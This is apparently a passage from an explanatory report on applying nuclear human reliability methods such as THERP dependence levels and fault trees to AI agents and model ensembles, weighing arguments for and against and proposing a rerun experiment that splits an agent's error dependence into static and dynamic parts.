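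In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which supports the model's factor for shared instructions. A vote among three programs cut the average number of failures in a million tests from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been less than one.

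In earlier experiments, new cues helped: reference texts reduced errors shared by model judges, and failing tests helped programming agents recover. The chemical pipeline has no such cue, because all three models read the same images. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a human reviewer. In their test, the reviewer would have received 37 of the 90 sets of answers. The risk model would also have to include the reviewer's own errors. A reviewer who saw only the same incomplete page might miss the same code as the models.

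### The case for carrying the methods over

The rules of probability are the same for operators and language models, so THERP's equation works for both, as long as the analyst has a suitable value for the degree of dependence.

Fault trees with explicit shared causes may suit AI systems better than human crews, because copies of a model have exactly the same weights, while operators with the same training still differ. An analyst could place "the page is incomplete" beside each model's own failure under an OR gate, as EPRI's method does with a shared human failure. If the page were incomplete 1% of the time and this always misled the models, the system would fail at least 1% of the time, however many models voted.

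The NRC's newer approach, in which the analyst examines how the first failure changes the context of later actions, also suits agents. The analyst has to infer what a crew of operators believes after the failure, but can read the text and files that an agent will use in its next step. These don't fully reveal how the model will respond.

### The case against

THERP's values were judgements about people, and there is no reason to expect them to suit language models. The measured correlations between repeated answers range from about 0.7 for one model to 0.95 for another, so even repeated tries by the same model don't correspond to a single level of dependence. Nuclear analysts have not settled the values for people either, and Cheng and colleagues describe dependence as a critical source of uncertainty in human reliability analysis.

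The methods also leave out negative dependence, in which programs or models fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Almeida and colleagues found it between human-written and model-written programs, but only on one of their three tasks and only for some groups of programs. The omission could matter for models like Qwen, which failed a third of the time.

Tunctürk and colleagues built their estimates on a reliability method that assumes a fresh session for every task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who developed the method, warn that agents with memory violate this assumption and need a fundamentally different model.

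The best reason not to borrow the nuclear values is that developers can measure dependence in AI systems. Nuclear analysts rely on judgement because they can't erase a crew's memory and run the same accident again, but a developer can restart an agent from the same point hundreds of times.

These objections apply mainly to the nuclear numbers and to factors such as elapsed time. They don't affect the fault trees or the arithmetic, so a developer could keep those and replace the assumed levels of dependence with measured ones.

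### Measuring dependence by rerunning a task

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at one step. A tester can save the text and files at that point, then run the next step many times in two versions. One keeps the mistake, and the other replaces it with the correct result and repairs any affected files. Let e be the next step's failure rate with the mistake, c its failure rate after the correction, and k its average failure rate across all tasks. The degree of dependence is then:

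a = (e − k)/(1 − k) = (c − k)/(1 − k) + (e − c)/(1 − k)

The first, static part of the sum measures how much harder than average the next step is on tasks where the agent made a mistake, even after someone has corrected the mistake. The second, dynamic part measures how much the mistake itself adds to that difficulty.

For example, if k is 5%, c is 20% and e is 40%, the degree of dependence is 0.37, of which 0.16 is static and 0.21 is dynamic. Removing the mistake from the agent's context and files would eliminate the dynamic part. Reducing the static part would require a better model, clearer instructions or other evidence.

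The tester could also remove the history, but this might hide information the agent needs. Changing who appears to have written the mistake would instead test whether apparent authorship affects the agent's ability to correct it. Song cites an experiment by Tsui in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as outside input.

Distinguishing failure rates of 20% and 40% would take about 80 independent trials of each version. The trials would need to cover many different mistakes, because rerunning one mistake 80 times shows only what follows that mistake, just as ten readings of one chemical's page revealed little about other chemicals. Zhao also advises testers to record the order of events and what they reset between runs. Zhao warns that changing the model, its instructions or its sources can make earlier results less relevant.
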